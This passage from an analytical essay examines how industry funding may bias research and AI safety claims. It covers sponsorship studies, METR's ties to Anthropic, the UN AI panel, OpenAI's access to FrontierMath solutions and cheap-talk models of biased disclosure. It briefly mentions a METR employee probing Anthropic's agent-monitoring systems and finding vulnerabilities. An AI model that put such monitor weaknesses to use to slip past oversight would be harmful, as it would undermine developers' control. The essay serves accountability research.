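The size of the gap also varies widely between fields. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favorable outcome were four to eight times higher when the manufacturer paid for the study than when industry paid nothing. None of the 16 intervention studies funded only by industry had an unfavorable result, compared with seven of the other 19. In surgery, *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* counted 11 earlier studies of the question. Five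 found an association with sponsorship and six did not.

### Choosing topics, choosing researchers, changing conclusions

Funders can shape a body of research by choosing its topics, choosing researchers who already agree with them, or getting researchers to change their conclusions. Each requires a different correction.

If funders only choose topics, every paper they pay for may be sound, and a reader who discounts those papers loses good information. But the reader is missing the research that nobody paid for. The food industry is an example. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that 40% of the industry-sponsored projects in one analysis were about lack of physical activity as a cause of ill health, and 10% were about highly processed food.

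Bias from a funder's choice of researchers is harder to detect. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "industrial selection" for a funder that picks from a varied pool of scientists, pays those whose views and methods suit it, and then doesn't interfere with their work. The scientists remain sincere. A reader should still discount a favorable paper somewhat, because its methods tend to produce such results, and should certainly not treat ten of these papers as ten independent confirmations.

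When most people see a funder's name, they imagine that the money changed the paper's conclusion, which would make that individual paper misleading. The Cochrane review cannot distinguish this effect from industrial selection, because both would produce much the same published record. Separating them would require following the same researchers before and after they took the money.

### Research on social media and AI

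Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 articles by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received funding from them, or collaborated with their employees, within the three to five years that each journal's disclosure policy covers. At least one author had such a tie in 49% of the articles. Only 20% of the articles revealed a tie anywhere in the text, and 13% declared a competing interest.

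The definition is broad enough to count an article if one of its authors had recently written a paper with a Microsoft employee, which is a much weaker tie than being paid by Microsoft. But the search also missed a lot of funding. When the researchers checked journal editors' CVs, they found that public records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

Of the 227 articles that explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had an industry tie. Without seeing the declaration, a reader would put the chance of a tie at 49%, so disclosure that depends on authors' own judgment tells readers very little here. A third of the academic editors also had a tie, and no article disclosed an editor's tie. Including estimated ties among anonymous reviewers, about 80% of the articles had an industry tie among their authors, editors or reviewers.

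Bak-Coleman and colleagues found evidence of slant in the choice of topics, but did not test whether findings within a topic leaned towards industry. Industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics, the area most likely to reveal harms caused by the platforms themselves. Ties were about as common as expected in the other three topics, mental health, political behavior and social networks. This pattern fits the suspicion that companies prefer research that puts the responsibility on users, but the researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the ties changed what people studied or the companies backed people who were already studying it. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the support, which hints at the second explanation.

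Its authors disclosed some ties of their own, including Microsoft funding for a research center that two of them belong to. A reader who judged by funders' names alone would have expected the paper to be lenient toward technology companies.

There is some evidence about changed conclusions, but only from a few hand-picked cases. A 2025 paper by Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared the statistical standards in several studies involving Meta. One internal study of benefits to users' well-being used a *p*-value threshold of 0.1, where the *p*-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect. A collaboration on the 2020 US election used a much stricter standard. It found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform, with a *p*-value of 0.015, which rose to 0.076 after a correction for testing many outcomes.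 The researchers therefore reported no significant effect, although the result would have passed the standard in the well-being study. The correction is good practice when a study tests many outcomes, so the election researchers may have done nothing wrong. But a company can still get a favorable record overall if its studies of benefits are lenient and its studies of harms are strict.

For AI research, the available studies mostly measure how common industry ties are. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, sorted 58,687 papers on language processing by their authors' employers. At least one author had an industry affiliation in 27.65% of the papers, and in more than a third of those from 2024. The study counts only affiliations, so it misses professors with company grants. It also does not examine the papers' findings, so it cannot detect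 any of the three kinds of influence. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest detecting one of them by comparing researchers' work before and after they join industry. They also note that the field's main conferences do not require authors to declare conflicts of interest, and propose adding a checkbox to the submission form.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is more closely related to safety claims. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI, 1,178 of them on safety and reliability, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The companies concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, while the universities did much more work on ethics and bias. Only 4% of company papers addressed areas of deployment that the study classes as high-risk, such as medicine, finance, persuasion and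 misinformation. Strauss and colleagues call this severe neglect, but the figure for universities was only 6%.

The universities published 2.3 times as many papers as the companies overall, but almost seven times as many on misinformation (53 against 8, after dividing each paper among its authors' institutions). On hallucinations and other errors of accuracy, the count was 28 to 24, so the companies devoted about twice as large a share of their papers to that subject as the universities did. Hallucinations embarrass developers, but they also drive away customers, which gives companies a reason to study them. Companies have less commercial reason to study how their models might spread falsehoods to people who aren't customers. These keyword counts are evidence about the choice of topics, but they do not show whether company researchers reach more favorable conclusions, and some of the university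 researchers may also have had company funding.

A developer can also influence outside research by paying for too little of it. In *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, Matias and Epps (2025) criticized OpenAI for offering grants of $5,000 to $100,000 for work on AI and mental health, when the median project grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health was $642,918. They argue that studies this small, without OpenAI's usage data, will be inconclusive, and that inconclusive studies help a company that faces lawsuits. Their article is an opinion piece written just after OpenAI announced the grants, so its claims about the studies' effects are predictions.

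### METR and the Anthropic shares

Outside evaluators are supposed to make safety claims more credible, so their own funding matters. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, naming METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, as an example. On 14 September the Substack author Kevin Bass (2026) alleged that METR was not independent of Anthropic at all, in a post that drew nearly 5 million views, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*.

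The alleged link is through Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder, who gave Anthropic shares to a nonprofit. Bass wrote that these shares were worth more than $7.7 billion and made up most of the portfolio of Moskovitz's Good Ventures Foundation, and that Good Ventures was the main funder of the organizations around METR. Bass argued that many of METR's backers would fail if Anthropic did, so METR could not risk harming it, and concluded that the evaluator was "on Anthropic's payroll."

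Moskovitz replied that all the shares were in the foundation, with "no personal benefit". That answers a charge of personal enrichment, but Bass's argument was about the organizations that depend on the foundation. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker closely tied to Good Ventures, said the shares had not gone to Coefficient Giving.

METR states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, described an earlier policy that allowed some donations from such employees, though not from senior decision-makers, and kept them below half of METR's funding. METR does receive what it calls "significant free tokens" (free use of the companies' models) for its general research and engineering as well as for evaluations. It is therefore not literally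 on the payroll of the companies it assesses, but it does get something valuable from them.

Bass's figures are less certain than they look. *Forbes* had estimated the donated stake at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, or $7.7 billion at the company's May valuation, so the figure in the post is the top of a range. Protos, which did not verify the allegations, noted that Good Ventures' latest available tax filing reports $10.1 billion in assets and does not mention Anthropic by name. METR's published list of supporters does not include Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, although Protos' *Amazon's $190B Anthropic stake has links to SBF* says that both support METR. The list ends with "many others" and includes pooled funds whose donors it does not name.

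Most of this was already public. *Forbes* had reported the share transfer, METR had named many of its donors, and Bass connected the two. METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026, but not how much of it came from donors who hold Anthropic shares, which is the figure a reader would most want.

Even that figure would not show the direction of any bias. Bass argued that the money gives METR a reason to protect Anthropic, and also that it finances alarm about AI, which creates demand for METR's work and makes Anthropic's models seem powerful. Either a reassuring or an alarming finding would fit this theory. A testable version is that METR treats Anthropic more gently than Anthropic's rivals. This is hard to check from METR's publications, because METR says it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

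Bass bases the argument on who pays METR and does not identify a finding that METR got wrong. METR has criticized Anthropic in public. METR (2026) reviewed part of the company's February risk report and objected that a survey Anthropic had cited provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. An evaluator might publish a few criticisms to seem independent, but these were specific, and Anthropic would have had the chance to dispute them.

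The clearest evidence of influence comes from METR's own account of how it depended on companies for access to their models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR wrote that its need for good working relationships had affected how it designed the exercise. It let any company withdraw silently partway through, and it did not often contest redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing suggests that they are wrong. But by its own account, dependence on access changed what it published, and a complete list of its donors would not have revealed this.

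Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, also looks beyond money, quoting METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic, and adds that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

METR's terms of access have improved. It did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal tools, and agreed that METR could publish without prior approval. Anthropic can ask for redactions only in limited areas such as customer data,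 and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified.

Not every evaluator has these rights. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes a three-level system in which evaluators at the lowest level, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. This restriction is a stronger reason for caution than anything in METR's list of donors, because when Anthropic quotes a favorable result from one of these evaluators, readers cannot know whether the company refused permission to publish an unfavorable one.

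### The UN panel

In July 2026 the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, published its first report, which named the panel's funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected that the report gave no amounts or conditions for the funding and no declarations of the members' own interests, but added that this was "not evidence of capture".

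Ahmed (2026) reported on 25 September, in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, that the UN's AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN had presented the panel as fully independent but then acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The panel's members had not publicly itemized their interests in July, when governments were first reading the report.

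No one has shown that the conflicts made any of the panel's findings wrong. *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*, from dpa-AFX, reports that the panel warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI, and that its co-chair Yoshua Bengio said science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm. These warnings would disappoint a donor who wanted reassurance, but a donor who fears AI, or who profits when people think it powerful, might welcome them, so their tone does not show whether funding influenced the findings.

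Tucker and colleagues also complained that the panel relied heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them for its statements about what AI can do, even though it had warned that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems. This complaint may matter more for accuracy, and a panel with no conflicts of interest could have the same problem.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

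FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that the research nonprofit Epoch AI released in November 2024 to test AI models. The following month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI did not disclose until after this announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

In January 2025, Epoch AI said its contract had prevented it from revealing OpenAI's role until around the o3 announcement, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to disclose it, especially to the mathematicians who wrote the problems. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch AI said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and that Epoch AI was holding back some solutions to check results independently. OpenAI staff said they had not trained o3 on the problems.

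A few months later, Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public, and it solved about 10% of the problems. The original 25% figure may still have been accurate, because OpenAI had used a different version of the model and more computing power. No evidence emerged that OpenAI had trained the model on the answers. But most people who read the 25% figure in December could not weigh that possibility, because they did not know that OpenAI had the answers.

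Disclosure would have helped readers more in this dispute than in the other two, and the useful part would have been the terms of OpenAI's support. Knowing only that OpenAI supported the benchmark would have made readers vaguely suspicious. If they had also known that OpenAI has most of the solutions, they would have known which error to worry about and how to test for it, by trying the model on problems whose solutions OpenAI has never seen.

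Epoch AI's *Funders* is more detailed than METR's list. It now gives dates and amounts for donations of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. But a developer that commissions a benchmark is a customer rather than a donor, so a list of donations might not include a payment like OpenAI's.

### How good a proxy a funder's name is

Even in medicine, where researchers have measured the link between funding and findings, readers cannot use that link to determine whether a particular sponsored result deserves less confidence or more. Suppose half of all new drugs work, and independent trials are favorable for 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't. After one favorable independent trial, the chance that the drug works is 80%. Sponsored trials are favorable 1.27 times as often. If all the extra favorable results are for drugs that don't work,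 the chance after a favorable sponsored trial is 63%. If sponsored trials are just as accurate but test better drugs, the chance is 91%.

Sponsored trials' conclusions don't always match their results, and sponsors choose easy comparisons, which suggests that these trials deserve somewhat less weight. But even at 63%, a favorable sponsored trial is more informative than no trial.

No comparable ratio exists for AI safety claims, and one would be hard to calculate because every frontier developer depends on large investors or a large parent company, leaving no group without such funders for comparison. A funder's name works better as a proxy for slant among outside evaluators, whose funding does differ, but the evidence so far is a handful of disputes in which nobody has shown a finding to be wrong.

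Current evidence suggests that knowing a funder's name helps readers predict which questions researchers study, but doesn't help much in judging whether a particular answer is wrong. Readers would learn more from the terms of the relationship, especially who can stop publication, who has seen the test answers, and who can withdraw access to the model.

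## How much an unverifiable safety claim can say when the developer's bias is known

Suppose a reader knew everything that real funding disclosures leave out, including the revenue targets that Anthropic redacted from its filing, and could work out exactly how far a developer's funders push it towards reassurance. The reader still couldn't check the safety claim, but Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk gives a way to calculate how much the reader could learn from it. In this model, even a small, known bias removes a surprising amount of information, mostly at the reassuring end of the scale.

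In the simplest version, safety is a number from 0 to 1, and outsiders initially think every value equally likely. The developer knows the true number and makes a claim about it. Outsiders then choose a safety level to act on, for instance by deciding how widely to use the AI model, and their loss is the squared difference between that level and the true one. Everyone knows the developer's bias, *b*, which is towards reassurance. If true safety is 0.60 and *b* is 0.05, the developer does best when outsiders act as if safety were 0.65. It doesn't want them to act on a much higher number, perhaps because people would then use the AI model where it fails and blame the developer.

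### Why exact claims turn into grades

Exact figures cannot remain credible in this setting, just as developers could not keep halving their figures while readers doubled them. The developer can add back whatever readers subtract to correct for exaggeration, plus another 0.05.

Unverifiable safety claims can still be informative if they are coarse, even when the developer is known to be biased. Suppose the developer rates its AI model's safety only as "low", "moderate" or "high", and outsiders take each word to mean the middle of the range it covers. A developer whose model is in the moderate range wants outsiders to think the model is slightly safer than it is. But saying "high" could raise their estimate too far, overshooting the developer's ideal by more than "moderate" would fall short of it. In that case, the developer is better off saying "moderate", which is true.

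The ranges have to have particular widths for this to work. Take an AI model whose safety, *t*, lies exactly on the boundary between two neighboring grades. Call the width of the lower grade *w* and the width of the upper grade *W*. Outsiders respond to the lower grade with *t* − *w*/2 and to the upper grade with *t* + *W*/2, while the developer's ideal is *t* + *b*. The boundary holds only if the developer is indifferent between the two grades, so its ideal must be halfway between the two responses:

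*b* + *w*/2 = *W*/2 − *b*, which gives *W* = *w* + 4*b*.

Each grade is therefore 4*b* wider than the one below it. If the upper grade were narrower, developers just below the boundary would gain by claiming it, and outsiders would have to lower their response to that claim until those developers no longer gained.

This rule also limits the number of grades. The widths of *j* grades must add up to 1, so the lowest grade has a width of 1/*j* − 2*b*(*j* − 1), which is positive only if *b* is below 1/(2*j*(*j* − 1)). Two grades are possible only when *b* is below 0.25, three when it is below 0.083 and four when it is below 0.042. Crawford and Sobel proved that claims fall into ranges like these under much more general assumptions. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in the proof, but the theorem was correct.

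Within a grade of a given width, outsiders' average squared error is the width squared, divided by 12. Weighting each grade by how often the developer uses it gives an overall error of

1/(12*j*²) + (*j*² − 1)*b*²/3.

The first term is the error that would remain if the *j* grades were equal, and the second is the error added because they are unequal. The table assumes that the developer uses as many grades as its bias allows.

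| Bias *b* | Grades | Widths, from least to most safe | Average squared error | Share of the original error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Exact figures | – | 0 | 100% |
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.04, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28, 0.36 | 0.007 | 92% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.33, 0.53 | 0.016 | 81% |
| 0.15 | 2 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.043 | 48% |
| 0.24 | 2 | 0.02, 0.98 | 0.078 | 6% |
| Above 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.083 | 0% |

The grades for high safety are the vaguest. At a bias of 0.05, the top grade covers everything from 0.47 to 1, so outsiders treat an AI model with a safety of 0.50 exactly like one with 0.99. The lowest grade covers only 0 to 0.13. The average squared error is 16 times as large after the most reassuring claim as after the least reassuring one. A developer that wanted to cause alarm would instead give precise reassurances and vague warnings.

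Anthropic's published grades for alignment risk, such as "very low" and "low", look somewhat like this. But developers also have honest reasons to use broad categories, mainly that they cannot measure the risk precisely, so coarse language is weak evidence of bias. Nobody has measured *b* for a real developer, so the table is much more useful for seeing how quickly information disappears as bias grows than for grading any particular announcement.

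Most of the loss arises because the developer exaggerates and outsiders correct for it. If outsiders accepted figures inflated by 0.05, their average squared error would be 0.0025, about a sixth of the 0.016 they get by responding rationally. Exaggerating does not make outsiders more confident on average, because their responses still average 0.5, the same as true safety. The developer's expected loss is outsiders' error plus *b*², or 0.018, but it would be 0.0025 if the developer could commit to telling the truth. A biased developer therefore has its own reason to want a way to prove its claims.

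### Learning how hard a funder will press

So far we have assumed that the developer and outsiders both know *b* before the developer makes its claim. Suppose instead that neither side knows yet how hard a funder will press. For example, the funder may have promised money on condition that the developer meets a revenue target, but not decided whether to insist on the target if a safety test delays a launch.

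Jain and Roy (2026) study this kind of uncertainty in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*. In their example, a company's headquarters asks a regional manager how much factory capacity to build. The manager wants more capacity than headquarters does, especially if demand is strong, and neither knows what demand will be. A market study that both can read reveals how far apart their interests are before the manager gives advice. A funding disclosure would have the same effect if it came before the safety claim and informed the developer and outsiders at the same time.

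Without the disclosure, the developer chooses its words according to the average bias it expects. Uncertainty around that average raises its expected loss by the same amount whatever it says, so outsiders' error is what the average bias would produce. With the disclosure, it is what the revealed bias would produce. The table compares two invented cases, each with two equally likely biases.

| Possible biases | Error without disclosure | Error if the bias is the smaller one | Error if it is the larger one | Average error with disclosure |
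|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 0.30 | 0.0433 | 0 | 0.0833 | 0.0417 |
| 0.10 or 0.24 | 0.0497 | 0.0308 | 0.0784 | 0.0546 |

Disclosure cuts the error by about 4% when the bias is either 0 or 0.30, and raises it by about 10% when the bias is either 0.10 or 0.24. The shape of the error curve explains both results. When the bias is between 0.083 and 0.25, the developer has two grades and the error is 0.0208 + *b*², so each equal increase in bias adds more error than the last. Moving from the average bias of 0.17 down to 0.10 lowers the error by 0.0189, but moving up to 0.24 raises it by 0.0287.

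Across the whole range, however, the curve bends the other way. It climbs steeply from zero and is flat above a bias of 0.25, where outsiders learn nothing from the claim. If they expect a bias of 0.15 and discover that it is 0.30, their loss rises by only 0.0400, because the claim can't be worse than useless. The most valuable news a funding disclosure can contain is that the funder has no influence. The bias is then zero, and outsiders' loss falls by 0.0433 because the developer can give an exact figure and be believed.

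The curve's slope drops suddenly wherever the developer loses a grade. Jain and Roy prove that some disclosure always helps if the average bias is exactly at one of those points. They also calculated the best disclosure policy for a wide range of possible biases. When the news mattered only through the conflict of interest, partial disclosure was best in about 41% of cases. Its gains over the better of full disclosure and silence were moderate. In the cases they highlight, where both possible announcements leave some doubt about the bias, the gain was at most about 12% of the listener's loss.

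The two invented cases assume that funding matters to outsiders only through the developer's bias, but real funding news can be useful in other ways. A large cloud contract might show that a developer will soon train a much more powerful AI model, and a regulator would want to prepare for that whatever the developer claimed about its present model. Jain and Roy include this kind of benefit in their general model. With biases of 0.10 or 0.24, the benefit would exactly cancel the damage if the news changed outsiders' own best response by as much as it changed the bias. Jain and Roy also assume that the news contains no information about the fact on which the listener needs advice. That would be false if, for example, funders put the most pressure on the developers whose AI models were least safe.

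Outsiders learn nothing more about safety from a disclosure made after the claim if the developer knew no more about its bias than they did when it chose its grade, because it based that grade on the average bias. In practice, a developer usually knows more about its funders than outsiders do, which changes the problem.

Outsiders would depend less on such news if they could commit in advance to how they would respond. For example, a regulator could promise to let a developer deploy its AI model as widely as its claim would justify, up to a fixed cap. At a bias of 0.15, the best cap is 0.85. Developers would exaggerate by 0.15 until they reached the cap, and the regulator would knowingly accept this. Its average loss would be 0.018, compared with 0.043 when it reinterprets every claim. Under this rule, revealing whether the bias is 0 or 0.30 would raise the average loss from 0.018 to 0.027,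 because the cap already deals well with moderate conflicts. A regulator might be able to keep such a promise, but the general public could not, because it makes no collective decision.

### Safety on more than one scale

A developer that wants the highest possible rating regardless of the truth can convey nothing on a single scale. But real safety claims cover several dangers, and *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, shows why comparisons between them can be credible even from such a developer. Suppose an AI model has one safety score for biological misuse and another for cyberattacks, both equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and the developer wants both to look as high as possible. If it says that protection is better in biology, outsiders raise their estimate of that score to 2/3 and lower their estimate for cyberattacks to 1/3. Saying the opposite would only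 swap the two estimates, so the developer has nothing to gain by lying. Outsiders' average squared error on each score falls from 0.083 to 0.056.

If the developer cares four times as much about its reputation on cyberattacks as on biology, a plain ranking no longer works, because the developer would always put cyberattacks first. Outsiders can still learn something if they raise their cyberattack estimate only slightly after a favorable claim about cyberattacks, and their biology estimate a lot after a favorable claim about biology. To do this, they need to know how much the developer cares about each danger, and information about its funders and their customers could help.

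If the developer cares only about a weighted sum of the scores, comparisons can reveal almost everything except that sum. But the sum is close to what people usually want to know, which is whether the AI model is safe enough overall. The argument also assumes that the developer's wishes are the same whatever the truth is. Chakraborty and Harbaugh note that when those wishes depend on the truth, comparisons can stop being credible if the developer cares much more about some dangers than others.

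Developers also have to find out how safe their AI models are. In *Information Design in Cheap Talk*, Lyu and Suen (2022) study a speaker who publicly chooses an investigation, sees the result in private and then reports it in words nobody can check. Their model has two possible states of the world, and sometimes the speaker and listener want the same thing in one of them. A developer and the public might, for example, both want to hold back an AI model that would cause a catastrophe. Under mild conditions, the best investigation for the speaker then includes a result that occurs only in that state. A warning based on that result would be conclusive, but the investigation might still miss some catastrophic AI models, so the absence of a warning would be less informative. Outsiders would need to know which tests the developer has committed to, and at present they rarely know the exact test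 conditions.

### Repeated claims

A developer that expects to make many more claims has a reputation to protect. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, consider a speaker and listener who interact indefinitely and learn the truth after every claim. If both care enough about the future, the listener can get complete honesty by threatening to ignore the speaker forever after a single lie. But carrying out the threat would hurt both, so after a lie they would be tempted to agree to start again, and a speaker who expects that has less reason to be honest.

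Once Kivinen and Kuzmics rule out threats that both sides would rather abandon, the listener can no longer get everything it wants. In the best arrangements that remain, the developer reports safety exactly, and outsiders reward it by acting more favorably than the facts justify, though by less than half of *b*. At a bias of 0.15, outsiders' average loss would be less than 0.006, compared with 0.043 for a single claim. The loss grows with the bias, but it need not exceed about 0.017 even when the bias is very large. Repetition therefore makes the bias matter much less, provided outsiders later learn the truth. That is doubtful for a rare catastrophe, since years can pass without one even if the AI model is unsafe.

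*Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (Jain, 2026) shows that listeners who never learn the truth can still discipline a speaker to some extent by counting how often it uses each message. Suppose outsiders expect a fifth of a developer's AI models to deserve its top grade, and treat any top grades beyond that quota as lower ones. With the squared losses used here, a developer that cannot increase its number of top grades does best to give them to its safest AI models, whatever its bias. But the method needs a long series of claims and a good estimate of how many AI models deserve each grade. Developers release only a few frontier models a year, and nobody knows what the right quota would be.

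### Several audiences

Developers address customers, investors and governments at once, and may want each to believe something different. Goltsman and Pavlov (2008), in *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences*, find that if a speaker cares equally about two audiences, a public claim works like a claim made to a single listener by a speaker whose bias is the average of the two. Suppose a developer wants customers to think its AI model safer by 0.40, and wants legislators to think it less safe by 0.30 because strict rules would hold back its rivals. It could tell neither audience anything credible in private, but its average bias in public is only 0.05, so it can use three grades, and both audiences learn as much as they would from a speaker with that small bias.

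This developer's conflicts of interest offset each other, so a reader who treated each one as another reason for distrust would misjudge it. If its interest in strict rules disappeared, its average bias would rise to 0.20 and the error would increase from 0.016 to 0.061. Conflicts that point the same way do not offset each other. A developer with a bias of 0.10 towards one audience and 0.50 towards another could use two grades in a private conversation with the first audience, but its public claims would convey nothing.

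*Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov, 2010) reports a laboratory experiment in which adding an audience changed how the speaker and the original listener communicated. Funding disclosures would be more useful if they identified the audience each funder wants to influence. A cloud company that resells an AI model cares a great deal about corporate customers, while an investor waiting to sell shares cares more about the stock market.

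### When nobody listens

Every result so far assumes that outsiders pay attention. There is always another equilibrium, which economists call babbling, where they ignore whatever the developer says. The developer then has no reason to match its words to the facts, so outsiders are right to ignore its claims. Intermediate patterns are possible too. At a bias of 0.05, the claim could have three grades, two or only one, with errors of 0.016, 0.023 and 0.083 respectively. *Cheap Talk* (Sobel, 2007) notes that both sides do better with more grades. However, neither side can bring about the better pattern alone.

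Game theorists have some reasons to expect the most informative pattern. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, propose that an equilibrium is implausible if the speaker with the worst facts would rather reveal them. At a bias of 0.05, a developer whose AI model has a safety of 0 wants outsiders to act as if it were 0.05. Under babbling they act as if it were 0.50, so the developer would rather be identified. With two grades they respond with 0.20, which is still too high. With three they respond with 0.07, which the developer prefers to being identified. Chen and colleagues support this test by analyzing cases where some speakers are honest or lying carries a penalty. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, reach a similar conclusion by assuming that higher claims always go with better facts and that people gradually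 learn to respond well to one another.

Experiments also suggest that people's messages tend to carry some information. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) cites several experiments in which speakers revealed more than the theory predicts, and listeners sometimes discounted biased messages too much and sometimes too little.

Babbling is still a serious risk for funding disclosure, because news about a funder could change which equilibrium people expect. Jain and Roy warn that their results fail if babbling follows the announcements. If readers respond to news of a large investor by dismissing everything the developer says, the developer has no reason to keep its grades honest, even if the investor's real influence is slight. At a bias of 0.05, the error would then rise from 0.016 to 0.083, a far larger increase than disclosure causes in any case where people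 keep listening.

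## Why revealing a hidden bias can make claims more or less informative

An AI developer usually knows what its funders want from it, while outsiders have to guess. In the autumn of 2026, outsiders disagreed about the direction of developers' bias. Some critics thought developers played down the risks of their models in order to sell them, which is how Zvi Mowshowitz read Anthropic's filing for investors. Others thought developers exaggerated the risks. A funding disclosure might settle such a disagreement, but settling it would not always make safety claims more informative.

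### The dispute over which way developers lean

By September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had declared that America's most advanced models were dangerously powerful and needed regulation and independent testing before release. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, an Associated Press account in the Los Angeles Times, reported what several experts thought the companies stood to gain. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the investment-data firm PitchBook, said the calls for caution seemed meant to win over investors before the companies went public and the US midterm elections took place. The large developers could also hold back smaller competitors by looking like the safest bet, "using the safety as the reason." Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said talk of existential risk diverted attention from existing dangers, such as the military use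 of AI.

Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's AI testing center, pointed out that the companies wanted to set the terms of their own audits and choose the evaluators, and weren't asking for more oversight from the center. Stosz now works for an evaluation lab, so he too has an interest in how audits are arranged.

Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years. That makes it less likely that the company started doing so to help its listing, though it could have had a lasting interest in rules that burden its rivals. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. A pause requires a developer to give something up, so it is better evidence of sincerity than a speech.

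Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, objected for the opposite reason. He fears catastrophe, and he thinks the companies' warnings "dissipate and redirect" the political will to prevent one. In his view, a warning can reassure people if it persuades them that the companies have the problem under control.

Competition from China further complicates the companies' motives. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* describes cheaper Chinese models that customers can run on their own computers as a threat to the American developers' business. Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, found the timing of the developers' calls for slower progress "very suspicious", but also believes they have real safety concerns. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, likewise thinks many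 of their views are "very genuinely held", but warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel".

The developers' funders disagree as well. Nvidia, which owns Anthropic shares and sells chips to the whole industry, might gain if safety rules protected its largest customers. But its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told President Trump there had been too much alarmism about AI.

So a reader could reasonably conclude that a developer might be biased towards reassurance, biased towards alarm, or almost unbiased. The bias might also differ from one danger to another. Shoker's complaint, for example, implies a bias towards alarm about future catastrophes and towards silence about present harms.

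### Why bad news can be easier to believe

Investors are similarly suspicious of stock analysts because they cannot tell which ones want to please the companies they cover. *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations* (Morgan and Stocken, 2003) showed that any uncertainty about an analyst's incentives prevents the analyst from conveying all of their information. Under certain conditions, an analyst whose interests match the investor's can credibly report bad news but not good news.

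To see why, suppose outsiders think a developer is equally likely to be aligned with them (a bias of 0) or biased by 0.30 towards reassurance. The developer knows its own bias. Everything else is as in the basic cheap-talk model.

If outsiders believed every figure, a biased developer whose model had a safety of 0.60 would report 0.90. Outsiders would realize that some reports of 0.90 were inflated and would act as if the model's safety were 0.75. An aligned developer with a true 0.90 would then want to report a higher figure to offset the discount. It would soon reach the top of the scale, so outsiders could not tell a model at 0.90 from one at 0.95.

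Very low figures don't have this problem. Even if its model is as unsafe as possible, the biased developer wants outsiders to act as if safety were 0.30. It gains nothing by claiming that safety is 0.10, so outsiders can conclude that a developer who claims this is aligned, and believe the figure. At the top of the scale, however, a biased developer with a somewhat worse model would also want to make any claim that impresses outsiders.

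Working out an equilibrium for this example shows how lopsided communication becomes.

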